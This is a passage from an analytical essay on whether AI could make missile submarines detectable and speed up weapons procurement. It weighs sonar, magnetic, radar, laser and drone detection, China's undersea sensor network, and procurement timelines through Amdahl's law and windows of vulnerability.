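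AI could improve this trade-off by distinguishing submarines from other noise more accurately. But an attacker also needs to know where the submarine is at the moment of the strike, which may be weeks after the first detection. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour takes at most two hours to cross the area that a sensor with a 10-kilometre range covers. Following it for 30 days would therefore take at least 360 handovers from one sensor to the next. If each handover had a 99 per cent chance of success and a lost submarine stayed lost, the chance of following it all month would be about 3 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per handover, it would be about 70 per cent.

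A real network might find the submarine again after losing it, but it might also start following something else. Tracking software joins successive reports into a path, and false alarms can form a path as convincing as a real one. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that tracking can fail, even with unlimited computing power, once false alarms become too dense. That density varies between systems, so better software might tolerate more false alarms, but it cannot make the sea quieter or the submarine more predictable.

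### What AI can add to passive sonar

A program trained on recordings can learn to distinguish the combinations of tones and rhythms made by a submarine's machinery from those made by a fishing boat. It can also monitor thousands of hydrophones continuously. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, the summary of a talk at MIT, Sanchez considers such programs the most promising route to better detection. He expects progress to be gradual, based on what they have achieved in unclassified research.

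Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, reaches much the same conclusion. In the research he reviewed, neural networks did best when engineers combined them with ocean physics and older methods of signal processing. They still performed worse as the submarine's sound became fainter relative to background noise, which is the case that matters most for missile submarines. He also found no comprehensive study of how well they perform when noise and sound transmission vary from place to place.

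Training data is another limit. *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI*, by Pfau, a US naval officer, lists the challenges of scarce data, data preparation, keeping models updated, and sailors' trust in the results. Language models learned from a huge public supply of text, but no comparable supply of recordings exists for quiet missile submarines. Navies guard the recordings they have, and a rival's newest submarine may appear in very few of them.

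More computing cannot recover a sound that never reached the hydrophones. Under ideal conditions, a listener can gain 6 dB by using four times as many hydrophones or by listening about 16 times as long. In practice, sound arrives unevenly across a long array and changes over time, so the gain is smaller.

AI's contribution to range is therefore limited by how much information current methods waste. Perfect software would extend the range by about 40 per cent if current methods fall 3 dB short of the best possible result, and would roughly triple it if they fall 10 dB short. The true shortfall is not public, which is the main reason for caution about Sanchez's conclusion. Navies may have better programs than the published ones. AI has also recently found methods in cryptography that human experts had missed, and it could do the same in signal processing, where experts have also worked for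 decades.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. Navies rely on it more as submarines get quieter. But the sound has to travel both ways, so doubling the range requires a gain of about 12 dB, compared with 6 dB for passive sonar. The submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives the crew time to move away. Active sonar is therefore most useful to a navy that does not mind being heard, such as one guarding its own waters.

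### A warmer and noisier ocean

Forecasts that submarines will become easy to detect usually assume that sound will travel through the water as it does now. Gilli and colleagues tested that assumption by simulating how sound travels at six places, using the temperature and salinity of 1970–1999 and those expected for 2070–2099. They found that detection ranges would shrink in most areas.

The effect was largest beyond the Bay of Biscay, where detection could become significantly harder. Transmission loss also increased moderately in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea. The change near Tenerife was modest. Transmission loss did not increase significantly in the South China Sea, one of the areas where Chinese missile submarines are thought to patrol.

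Distant submarines are harder to hear when surface water is warmer, partly because sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* explains that warmer surface water bends sound down into cooler layers.

The Gilli simulations cover the end of the century, so they are weak evidence about the 2030s. They also leave out changes in background noise, which can happen much faster. Stefanick reports that increased shipping has recently raised noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, by about 10 dB a decade. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, 10 dB more noise cuts the detection range by about two-thirds, and a 6 dB improvement in software would restore only part of that loss.

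### Magnetic sensors, radar and lasers

Other detection methods do not depend on sound, so quieter machinery would not defeat them. Their limits are mostly physical, and AI affects only some of those limits.

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the detection range requires an instrument eight times as sensitive. Stefanick puts the usual range at about one kilometre. Some researchers claim that quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through their effect on atoms, could reach six kilometres. That would require a 216-fold improvement in sensitivity, and covering 10 million square kilometres at that range would still take about 88,000 fixed sensors.

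*Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) suggests that these instruments could end the stealth that submarines have relied on for decades. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) predicts that they will help find submarines and mines, but cites an earlier analysis that predicted little effect on missile submarines. Sanchez thinks quantum sensors do not address what limits detection today. A more sensitive instrument also picks up more of the natural variation in the magnetic field. AI might filter out some of that variation, but would not change how fast the signal weakens with distance. Stefanick says longer-range magnetic sensors would be easy to fool with decoys.

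Satellite radar might detect a deep submarine's wake, though it cannot see the submarine directly. Turbulence and underwater waves behind the hull can spread upwards and slightly change the surface. American and Soviet scientists put great effort into this idea. In later Chinese simulations, the chance of detection fell sharply if the vessel was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are both slow and deep. AI could help because it is good at finding faint patterns in images, but it cannot recognise a pattern that the waves have erased. Stefanick found no public evidence that radar can reliably follow missile submarines in the open ocean.

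Laser systems can search for submarines by shining light into the water and detecting what the hull reflects. *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* (Lisman 2019), a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a maximum depth of about 200 metres and mentions projections of 500. Detection gets harder with depth because water absorbs and scatters the light on the way down and again on the way back. If the light fell to 37 per cent of its strength every 25 metres, a submarine at 200 metres would return about 3,000 times less light than one at 100 metres.

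Clouds also obstruct lasers on satellites. They cover between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, for example. If 80 per cent of passes were cloudy, independently of each other, a satellite would miss three in a row about half the time. AI could help distinguish a submarine's reflection from a whale's, but better interpretation would not solve the problems of clouds and lost light. Sanchez concludes that lasers and space-based sensors would need technical advances far beyond anything now plausible.

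A few physicists are studying whether submarines can be found by the antineutrinos their reactors emit. These particles pass through almost anything, including detectors, so a detector has to be very large to register any. AI has little to do with this limit either. A Cold War study gave a rather negative assessment of finding submarines with antineutrinos in the open ocean. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) reconsiders the idea because detectors have improved and more countries now send missile submarines to sea.

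### Underwater drones

Drones could carry short-range sensors close to a submarine. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that drones are increasingly constraining missile submarines, and questions whether a navy can afford to keep its submarines ahead of them for decades.

AI could remove one obstacle to tracking submarines with drones by making the drones more autonomous. A drone far from base has to deal with currents, reefs and fishing nets without an operator, and following a submarine by sound takes constant judgement. Stefanick expects large improvements in autonomy over the next 20 years. The drones' energy supply and communications are harder to improve with software.

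He cites a Chinese naval study of a large drone with a new hydrogen and oxygen power system. The drone's calculated range was 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or 2,780 kilometres at 9.3. Even at the lower speed, it would run out of energy after about 12 days. Following a submarine through a 70-day patrol would therefore take at least six drones in succession, not counting the time each spent travelling to and from the patrol area. Diesel engines would last longer but are noisy. A small nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, but making it quiet would bring the drone close to the size and cost of an attack submarine.

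Nobody would know in advance where one drone would have to take over from another, so replacements would need to be waiting everywhere. Stefanick assumes that a drone could call for help from up to 10 kilometres away, which he considers generous because a signal that loud might alert the submarine. Spacing drones 10 kilometres apart over 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 of them, with many more in transit or under repair. Longer-lasting batteries would not reduce the number on station, because that number depends on how far a drone can signal without the submarine hearing it.

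*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) similarly objects that cheap drones' sensors will have a short range whatever they measure. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that the United States had no major operational programme for large underwater drones, though he thought this could change quickly. He also described physical limits on drones' range, speed and communication. These arguments are strong against drones that follow submarines across an ocean, but much weaker against drones that wait in a narrow strait or outside a port, where a navy would need far fewer.

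### The case for transparent oceans

The best argument that the oceans could become transparent is that combining several weak sensors might reveal a submarine that any one of them would miss. David Stupples, in an article published by City St George's, University of London, expects AI to combine data from many sensors and direct the search itself. He compares this to meteorology's move from observing the weather to forecasting it, and thinks the oceans could become transparent by the 2030s.

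A network that requires two sensors to agree gives fewer false alarms but misses more submarines. Suppose a sonar and a magnetic sensor each give a false alarm in one decision out of 1,000, and each detect a submarine within range half the time. If their errors are independent and the network reports a submarine only when both agree, false alarms fall to one in a million, but the network detects only a quarter of the submarines within range of both. A magnetic sensor with a range of one kilometre also covers only 1 per cent of the area covered by a sonar with a range of 10 kilometres, so in most of the ocean the network would not have readings from both sensors to combine.

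AI could do better than this simple rule by combining faint evidence from every sensor before deciding whether a submarine is there. Stefanick agrees that this approach usually works better. However, it requires the sensors to send much more raw data, and underwater links can carry very little. Processing the data on each sensor reduces the load but discards some of the faint evidence that gives the method its advantage. Stupples's comparison with weather forecasting also has a weakness, because forecasters do not face an opponent trying to mislead them.

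*Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University report by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, looks further ahead, to the 2050s, and warns that the task of keeping missile submarines hidden might become "insuperable". That time horizon is reasonable because submarines that enter service in the 2030s should still be at sea then. The report examines broad fields of science instead of particular devices, which reduces the risk of missing an unexpected invention but makes its forecast harder to check than a calculation of a known sensor's range.

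Sanchez's rough calculations have the opposite strengths. They are convincing when a technology falls short by a factor of a thousand, as lasers might, but they cannot rule out an effect that nobody has thought of. Because such an effect is possible, Stefanick urges the United States to keep testing new combinations of sensors. He also points out that a network able to watch an ocean would be highly visible, so its targets could prepare decoys and jamming well before it was ready.

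In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Jones and David Victor side with the sceptics. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits networks of connected sensors and weapons, and that stealth will matter more than connectivity.

### China's undersea network

China has the most ambitious known plan for monitoring the sea. Graham and Singer describe its Transparent Ocean strategy, a five-layer system reaching from the seabed to space, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. In an exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time. China announced in 2017 that it would spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

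Chinese articles have claimed that an AI-assisted system could reduce an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, replied that this would take many connected layers of active and passive sensors and probably a large amount of data on how the target submarines sound. According to Asia Times, they found no proof in the reports that China had developed and tested such a network to the standard required. DW reports that Western military experts doubt the system is an immediate threat. Even if the figure were correct, a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine would be too low for a reliable disarming strike.

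Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, takes Chinese progress more seriously. He warned a US congressional commission in March 2026 that underwater drones could transform the naval balance in the region, especially in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait (Horowitz 2026). He expects China and the United States to pursue similar technology over the next 10 to 15 years. China could field it first, because manufacturing constrains it less and its military is more willing to use imperfect systems.

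China showed two very large underwater drones at a parade in September 2025, but Jones told O'Connor that outsiders could not know whether the drones were operational or misdirection. He gave more weight to China's large seabed surveys in the western Pacific, which are useful for science and mining as well as for planning submarine warfare.

All this threatens American attack submarines more than American missile submarines. Attack submarines would have to enter the waters near China in a war over Taiwan, while missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away. The network would also help China protect its own missile submarines by exposing American submarines that come to hunt them.

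### How the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines

Navies have tracked missile submarines without AI. In the 1950s, the United States began placing hydrophones on the seabed to listen for Soviet submarines. American attack submarines could then follow them for long periods, sometimes from when they left port. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

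Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, whose research Winter-Levy cites, see this record as evidence that a secure second strike is harder to maintain than most theorists assumed. The record does show that hiding at sea is not enough by itself, but the method depended on two advantages that AI does not supply.

The American submarines were much quieter than the Soviet ones and could keep up with them without being detected. Passive sonar mainly gives the direction of a sound, so the follower has to manoeuvre and compare directions to work out the distance. If it cannot move faster than its target while staying quiet, it will probably lose contact. In 2021, an American general described Russia's newest attack submarines as nearly as quiet as American ones, and Stefanick thinks Russia's new missile submarines may be close behind. He thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its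 old advantage over either Russia or China.

The US Navy also has fewer attack submarines to hunt ballistic missile submarines with. It had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and in a war it would want them for many other tasks.

### Why geography favours American submarines

American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean and usually patrol alone. Most Chinese and Russian ones stay closer to home in "bastions", areas that their navies can protect with aircraft, ships and mines. Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to hear, and their ports are near the territory of American allies, so a rival has a better chance of detecting them as they leave port.

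Watching a strait takes far fewer sensors than watching an ocean. Chinese researchers estimated how far away American sensors could detect Chinese submarines by sound near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between Japanese islands that leads to the open Pacific.

| Type of sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

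A line across the strait would need as few as two seabed arrays or as many as 25 to detect a slow submarine. AI could help a great deal here, because a modest increase in detection range might close the remaining gaps. However, the line would detect a submarine only once, as it crossed, and another vessel would then have to follow it. China can also avoid detection by the line if it keeps its submarines inside the strait. Their missiles could not reach the whole United States from there, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that China's land-based mobile missiles can.

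Stefanick estimated how long it might take to search a bastion. He assumed that five missile submarines each patrolled a known area of 600,000 square kilometres, and that two American attack submarines searched each area at 10 kilometres an hour, hearing everything within 10 kilometres. Each pair could cover its area once in about 63 days. But a missile submarine can move into water already searched, so reaching a 95 per cent chance of finding each one would take about 180 days.

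If AI doubled the detection range, the 180 days would fall to about 90, and the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10 per cent to about 45 per cent. So even a gradual improvement could matter in a bastion. But these figures overstate the hunters' chances because they leave out decoys, false alarms and any attempt to stop the search.

The defender would also be searching for the hunter. Its chance of finding the hunter before the hunter finds the missile submarine is a/(a + b), where a is the rate at which the defender's search succeeds and b is the rate at which the hunter's does. If the defender's rate is three times the hunter's, its chance is 75 per cent. Doubling only the hunter's rate lowers this to 60 per cent, while doubling both leaves it at 75. Stefanick expects AI to help the defender at least as much as the hunter, since the defender can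 leave sensors in the same place for years and knows which of the recorded sounds came from its own vessels. Russia is also developing a drone with a stated range of 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine and lead hunters away.

Experts disagree about how exposed Chinese submarines are today. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* argues that an American attack submarine can find and sink a Chinese missile submarine before it fires. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were too quiet for the US Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis began, and that the navy should follow each one from the start of its patrol. The two views are compatible if the United States can follow some submarines from port but would struggle to find a fleet that had already dispersed.

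American submarines are much harder to find. Their patrol areas are about ten times as large as the bastions, so the 180-day search would take about five years. Doubling the detection range would cut that to two and a half years. Stefanick considers them essentially invulnerable at sea now and probably for at least the next 20 years.

Britain is in a more difficult position because every patrol begins from the same base in Scotland. Its patrolling submarine also has a large ocean to hide in, and warmer water may make it harder to hear by the end of the century, but a rival that could follow it from port would not have to search the ocean.

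## How fast AI could speed up the building of weapons and sensors

An attacker that wanted to watch the open ocean, or to stop the missiles that survived its first strike, would need more sensors, drones and interceptors than any country has today. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could be ready in two to five years. The largest American weapon programmes take 11 or 12 years to deliver even a first usable version. AI could close much of that gap if most of those years are spent on engineering and paperwork, but much less if they are spent waiting for parts, building hulls and running tests.

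### How long large programmes take

The best public measure of how long new weapons take to field is GAO's July 2026 assessment. Forty-three of the Defense Department's major programmes had reached initial operational capability, the point at which the first units can use and maintain a new system. They took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 still under way were scheduled to take an average of 149 months. GAO thinks the average will rise, because several programmes have postponed important tests without changing their final dates.

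| Programme | Start | First operational use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel land-based missile | Development began in September 2020 | Early 2030s | About 10 years or more |
| Columbia-class missile submarine | Construction of the first boat began in late 2020 | October 2030 | About 10 years, after years of design |
| Polar missile-warning satellites | 2018 | 2030 | About 12 years |
| E-130J aircraft, which will relay orders to submarines | Main contract signed in December 2024 | Secret | Unknown |

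The Air Force originally planned to have Sentinel in service in 2029. In January 2024 the programme's costs passed a legal limit that forced the Pentagon to reconsider it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*, the review put the cost at $140.9 billion and the delay at several years. In *Delivering deterrence*, the U.S. Air Force promises to finish restructuring the programme by the end of 2026, almost three years after the costs passed the limit. GAO reports that officials have also considered redesigning parts of the system and changing its requirements.

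Columbia's problems are in the shipyards. In July 2025 the first submarine was at least 18 months behind its contract schedule. The builders have since brought all its main sections to one yard in Connecticut, and they hope to deliver it more than a year before the Navy's estimate of March 2029. AI might produce a better work schedule, but it can't increase the number of people who can work inside the hull at once, which falls as the hull fills with equipment.

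The relay aircraft looks easier, since engineers are installing communications equipment in an existing transport plane. But they found that the equipment needs to be lighter to fit, and the Navy has delayed its production decision by about a year. AI could plausibly help reduce the weight, because that is a design problem.

### Some faster programmes

GAO studies the most expensive unclassified American programmes, which are not a representative sample of what an attacker might build. Secret programmes may be quicker, and so may Chinese ones. Pimpale thinks China's stronger industry would help it in a long AI race.

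Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, shows how quickly a commercial company can build a large satellite network. SpaceX announced the project in January 2015, launched two test satellites in February 2018 and opened a public trial service in October 2020, less than six years after the announcement. By October 2025 it had launched 10,000 satellites. The company builds them in large numbers, launches them on its own rockets and corrects faults in the next batch. An attacker trying to track submarines would have a harder task, because internet customers can tolerate brief gaps in service, but a submarine could escape during a brief gap in tracking.

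The Pentagon has begun to buy some satellites in a similar way. In December 2025 it ordered 72 satellites that will track missiles from low orbit. The first launches are planned for spring 2029, about three and a half years after the order. That date may slip, since the first batch in the series was running 13 months late when GAO reported on it.

Governments have also built nuclear weapons quickly without AI. The US Navy started the Polaris missile programme in late 1956 and sent the first submarine armed with Polaris on patrol in November 1960. The builders saved time by lengthening an attack submarine they had already begun. So 12 years is how long large American programmes take under today's rules and priorities, and a frightened or determined government could probably build faster, even without AI.

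### Which stages AI can shorten

The examples in the table come from GAO's assessment. Each shows something that has held up a recent American programme.

| Stage | Where AI could save time | What caused a recent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawing parts and comparing alternatives | A shortage of engineers put off a review of a new sonar ship by almost a year |
| Software | Writing, testing and correcting code | Sentinel's team had to settle what its software should do |
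| Compliance | Drafting and checking documents | By October 2025 the Air Force had approved 7 of 80 plans for certifying the new presidential aircraft |
| Parts | Finding suppliers and designing substitutes | Shortages and slow deliveries helped delay a set of missile-warning satellites by eight months |
| Tooling and manufacture | Designing equipment and planning work | Late materials and a lack of experienced workers kept attack submarines to about one a year instead of two |
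| Testing | Simulating tests and analysing results | Old aircraft that support a cruise missile's test flights were too often out of service |
| Launch | Planning flights | A missile-warning satellite finished in January 2026 had to wait until at least October for a rocket |
| Training | Writing manuals and running simulators | Pilots had too few of the new helicopters that will guard missile silos to train on |

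AI now saves the most time on software. Pimpale wrote in 2026 that models could complete hour-long programming tasks about 80 per cent of the time, and the best models have improved considerably since. Faster coding can still make little difference to a whole programme, as Sentinel shows. By January 2026 its team had written about 18 per cent of the code, and the amount had hardly grown since late 2024 because the team had switched to working on requirements first. AI may help engineers notice conflicting requirements, but someone with authority still has to choose between them.

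There is less evidence for other kinds of engineering. Pimpale points out that Anthropic is training its models in electrical engineering and has demonstrated their skill at 3D modelling. He also says that current models often make mistakes about how physical objects behave. He attributes these mistakes to a lack of training data and expects AI companies to fix them. The training and demonstrations suggest that models are improving, but we can't tell from them how many months AI has saved on any real weapon.

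Compliance work is mostly reading and writing, so AI should suit it well. A model could probably draft all 80 certification plans in days, but officials would still have to check and take responsibility for them. GAO lists nuclear software certification as a schedule risk for both Sentinel and the new cruise missile. Mathematical proofs like those Claude wrote for open-source software might shorten certification if officials accepted them.

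The later stages depend more on physical work, though better design can shorten them indirectly. The US Navy began building its Constellation-class frigate before finishing the design. Three years later, the functional design was only 87 per cent complete and the estimated weight had grown by more than 1,100 tonnes. In November 2025 the Navy cut its order from 20 ships to two. Using AI to find the design problems before construction might have saved years of rework.

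AI could help design the new sonar ship, which will listen for submarines, but the ship would still have to be built. Its functional design was about 20 per cent complete in January 2026, and the Navy expects the first ship to take 48 months to build after the design is finished.

Some delays come from funding rather than engineering. The Air Force stretched production of the new cruise missile by a year because of budget limits, and late funding from Congress delayed the launchers for a hypersonic missile battery by six months.

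### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, gives the time saved when only part of a job gets faster. If a job takes time T, and a share p of it runs s times faster, the new time is:

T × (1 − p + p/s)

If AI makes 40 per cent of a 12-year programme ten times faster, the programme takes 12 × (0.6 + 0.04), or about 7.7 years. Even if that 40 per cent took no time, the rest would take 7.2 years.

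The polar missile-warning satellites come close to this example. Their first phase, from 2020 to 2024, covered design, development and the purchase of some hardware. The second phase, from 2024 to 2031, covers manufacturing, assembly, testing and launch. If AI had made the whole first phase ten times faster, the program would have taken about 7.4 years instead of 11.

The formula assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends. In practice the stages overlap, and speeding one up saves no time if the programme is waiting for something else. GAO reports that software contributed to earlier delays on one set of tracking satellites but no longer determined their launch date. The formula can also understate the time saved, because it leaves out the rework that better design prevents.

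Pimpale cites Amdahl's law and accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up research once people could no longer run experiments fast enough to supply it with results.

### Whether two to five years is plausible

Finishing a 12-year programme in five years requires cutting at least 58 per cent of the time, and finishing it in two years requires cutting at least 83 per cent. If AI makes work ten times faster rather than eliminating it, the work it speeds up must account for at least 65 per cent of the original time to meet the five-year target and 93 per cent to meet the two-year target. The result also depends heavily on how long the programme would have taken without AI.

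| Time without AI | 40% of the work ten times faster | 60% ten times faster | 80% ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years (large military programme) | 7.7 years | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 5.75 years (Starlink, from announcement to public trial) | 3.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 3.5 years (new tracking satellites, from order to first launch) | 2.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |

Pimpale's estimate is hard to believe for anything like the Sentinel missile or a new submarine, but it is reasonable for a satellite network built the way SpaceX builds its own. Satellites are a large part of what he thinks an attacker would need.

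Completing the network would take much more than a first launch, however. Pimpale's plan calls for 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and SpaceX needed more than six years to launch its first 10,000 production satellites. His cost figures imply that each interceptor would weigh about a tonne, so a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes would have to fly 1,000 times. Finishing in two years would require nearly ten flights a week and factories that produce about 137 interceptors a day. Finishing in five years would require about four flights a week and 55 interceptors a day.

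An attacker would need several such projects to finish at about the same time. If it needed three, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready within five years, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be about 51 per cent. Its forces would then have to train together with the new equipment.

Pimpale counts time from when a country gains its lead in AI, and it supports his case that the country could have started building before then. The United States, for example, already plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. But AI would save less time on a project with a head start, because once the design is finished, most of the remaining work is manufacturing and testing, the stages that AI shortens least.

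### Whether costs could fall tenfold

Pimpale's forecast of a tenfold fall in costs is a separate claim from his forecast about time. In his June 2026 article, he supports the cost forecast with the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% |
| Overheads, such as finance, legal work and sales | 21–22% |
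| Cost of revenue, such as parts, assembly and launch operations | 31–51% |

If AI eliminated all research and overhead costs, the companies would still have to pay the cost of revenue, which is 31 per cent of total costs at one company and 51 per cent at the other. Total costs would therefore fall two- to threefold. For a tenfold fall, the cost of revenue would also have to drop by about 68 per cent at the first company and 80 per cent at the second.

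Pimpale replies that much of the cost of parts also pays for the supplier's brainwork. His example is the star tracker, a device that determines which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. The rest mainly covers development and the tests that qualify it for space, spread over few sales. The cost of revenue also includes the salaries of quality and test engineers.

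This reply makes a tenfold fall in costs possible, but only under generous assumptions. If AI removed two-thirds of the cost of revenue and all other costs, total costs would fall almost tenfold at the company where cost of revenue is the smallest share of the total, and about sixfold at the other. But qualification tests are partly physical, because someone must shake the device, heat it and put it in a vacuum. Some of the saving on star trackers would also come from buying them in bulk, which doesn't require AI.

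Both companies are still spending heavily to develop new rockets, so their research budgets are probably larger than an established manufacturer's. Pimpale expects bigger savings on military products, because they need more documentation and because staff with security clearances are scarce and expensive. An AI would need clearance only once. He also cites a 2021 index that ranks aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate. The index gives some indication of which tasks AI might affect, but very little of how far prices would fall.

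The polar satellites offer a rough check from the military side. Their first phase cost $2.2 billion and their second $1.89 billion. Making the whole first phase free would cut the total by a factor of about 2.2, but that overstates the possible saving, because the first phase included some hardware. The first phase also took only about a third of the time, so eliminating it would still leave seven years of work. A programme could therefore become much cheaper without becoming much quicker.

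AI that found software faults sooner could save months on a weapons or sensor programme while saving almost no money. Software accounts for between 1 and 5 per cent of the total cost of the new nuclear cruise missile, the relay aircraft and several satellite programmes, so eliminating that cost would hardly change the price of any of them. But faults in the flight software of one missile-warning satellite helped cause delays, and the contractor put its testers on round-the-clock shifts to avoid more.

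Lower costs can sometimes speed up development and production. A government that paid a tenth as much for each satellite could open several production lines or test three designs at once. This works best for things that many factories can make separately, and works badly for submarines because a navy that ordered ten times as many would still wait years for the first one.

### If AI improves much faster, or robots do the building

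Pimpale's forecast does not assume any progress in robotics. If robots became good at assembly, AI would also shorten the stages that now limit how much it can speed up a programme. Suppose that 40 per cent of a 12-year programme runs ten times faster because AI does the thinking, another 30 per cent runs three times faster because robots do the building, and the remaining 30 per cent, mostly tests, launches and decisions, takes as long as before. The programme would then take about 5.3 years, including 3.6 years for the unchanged part.

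To get down to two years, the attacker would have to shorten that last part too. Very capable AI might replace some tests with simulation or choose tests from which engineers would learn more. It might also design weapons around existing parts and factories, as the builders of the first Polaris submarine did when they used a half-built hull. All of this is physically possible, but engineers can trust a simulation only as far as they have checked it against real tests, and new kinds of weapon have the fewest real tests. An attacker could skip tests, but it would then be less sure that its weapons worked when it most needed to know.

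How quickly a country could build weapons would also depend on how many robots it already had. It would lose part of its lead if it had to build robot factories first. But if its civilian industry already used robots in large numbers, it could start at once, and its capacity to build weapons would be hard to judge from its military budget.

In the more extreme scenario, AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that this "could really change the calculus" for deterrence, and she thinks governments should take it seriously even if they consider it unlikely. Winter-Levy's argument that armed forces absorb new technology slowly would still hold for governments as they are now. It would weaken if leaders came to trust AI to make many of the decisions involved, and nobody has experience of how quickly that might happen.

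### What needs little new hardware

Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up much less when nearly all the work is software. If 90 per cent of the work in a one-year project to improve satellite image analysis were done ten times faster, the project would take a little over two months.

Cyber operations are one example of work that AI could speed up without new factories. Claude found its attack on the HAWK signature method in 60 hours. Getting into a nuclear command network and staying there would still take much longer, mostly for reasons other than procurement.

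The other example is better analysis of data that a country already collects. A new program could search years of stored satellite images for missile trucks, or old sonar recordings for a submarine that nobody noticed at the time. It could also extend the range of every existing listening array at once, with no new equipment in the water. A navy could test the program on recordings of its own submarines, whose positions it knows, although a rival's submarines would sound different.

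The armed forces may be slow even to update software. The US Navy is fitting fighter aircraft with an infrared sensor that needs two software updates to make it more reliable. Trouble integrating the updates with the aircraft's software delayed the first by three months. The second is more than a year late, partly for the same reason, and will not arrive until fiscal year 2028. Analysts who work on stored data at a headquarters avoid most of these delays because they don't have to change the software on an aircraft.

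Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals might not know such a breakthrough had happened. They could see someone covering the seabed with sensors or building a huge missile defence, and would have time to respond. But if an intelligence agency got more out of the data it already had, they could find out only from a spy or by noticing that someone kept finding their submarines.

A rival may also see hardware without knowing what it is for. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty bans, as something like a data centre. A radar constellation would need no disguise, because governments have many ordinary uses for one. A rival could count the satellites and still not know how well the software behind them could find its missile trucks.

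### Windows of vulnerability

A window of vulnerability is a period when an attacker has a new ability that the defender has not yet countered. Winter-Levy describes it as a race between how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage and how quickly the threatened state adapts. A window can open because AI advances very fast, or because a government reacts slowly to ordinary progress.

The length of the window is the time the defender takes to notice the threat, plus the time it takes to respond, minus the time the attacker takes to get ready. The table uses invented times, all counted in years from when the attacker starts work.

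| Threat and response | Attacker ready after | Defender notices after | Response takes | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New satellites, answered with new submarines | 4 | 1 | 11 | 8 years |
| New satellites, answered with decoys and different patrols | 4 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Secret gain in data analysis, answered with decoys and different patrols | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 years |
| The same secret gain, but the defender prepares from the start | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 6 months |

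AI matters most for the times in the first column. If it cut the attacker's four years to 18 months, the window in the second row would be six months instead of none. But the secret gain in the third row creates an even longer window, although the response is just as quick, because the defender doesn't know for three years that it needs to respond. A government worried about AI should therefore put substantial effort into finding out what its rivals can do, and should take simple precautions without waiting for proof.

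In a related proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States develop ways to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled military threats and put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race to advanced AI. This would mean moving from the third row of the table towards the fourth.

To exploit a window, the attacker has to know that it is open, trust its new ability and act before the defender catches up. A six-month window might close before a cautious government had finished checking that it existed. However, Pimpale expects a country with much better AI to answer each countermeasure quickly, so a closed window could open again.

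Slow procurement protects the defender, but it also delays the defender's repairs. The United States has operated the Minuteman III missile for more than 50 years, although its designers intended it to last ten (GAO, 2025). Because its replacement, Sentinel, is late, Minuteman may have to stay in service through 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to Air Force Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). The Navy plans to start retiring its present missile submarines in 2027, three years before the first of their Columbia-class replacements is due to enter service. If AI exposed a weakness that only new missiles or submarines could correct, the weakness might remain for a decade.

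A defender with equally good AI could shorten its own programmes as much as the attacker did, though shipyards and test ranges would limit how fast either side could go. A defender far behind in AI would have to build at today's speed, unless it relied on cheap measures, such as decoys, that take months instead of years.
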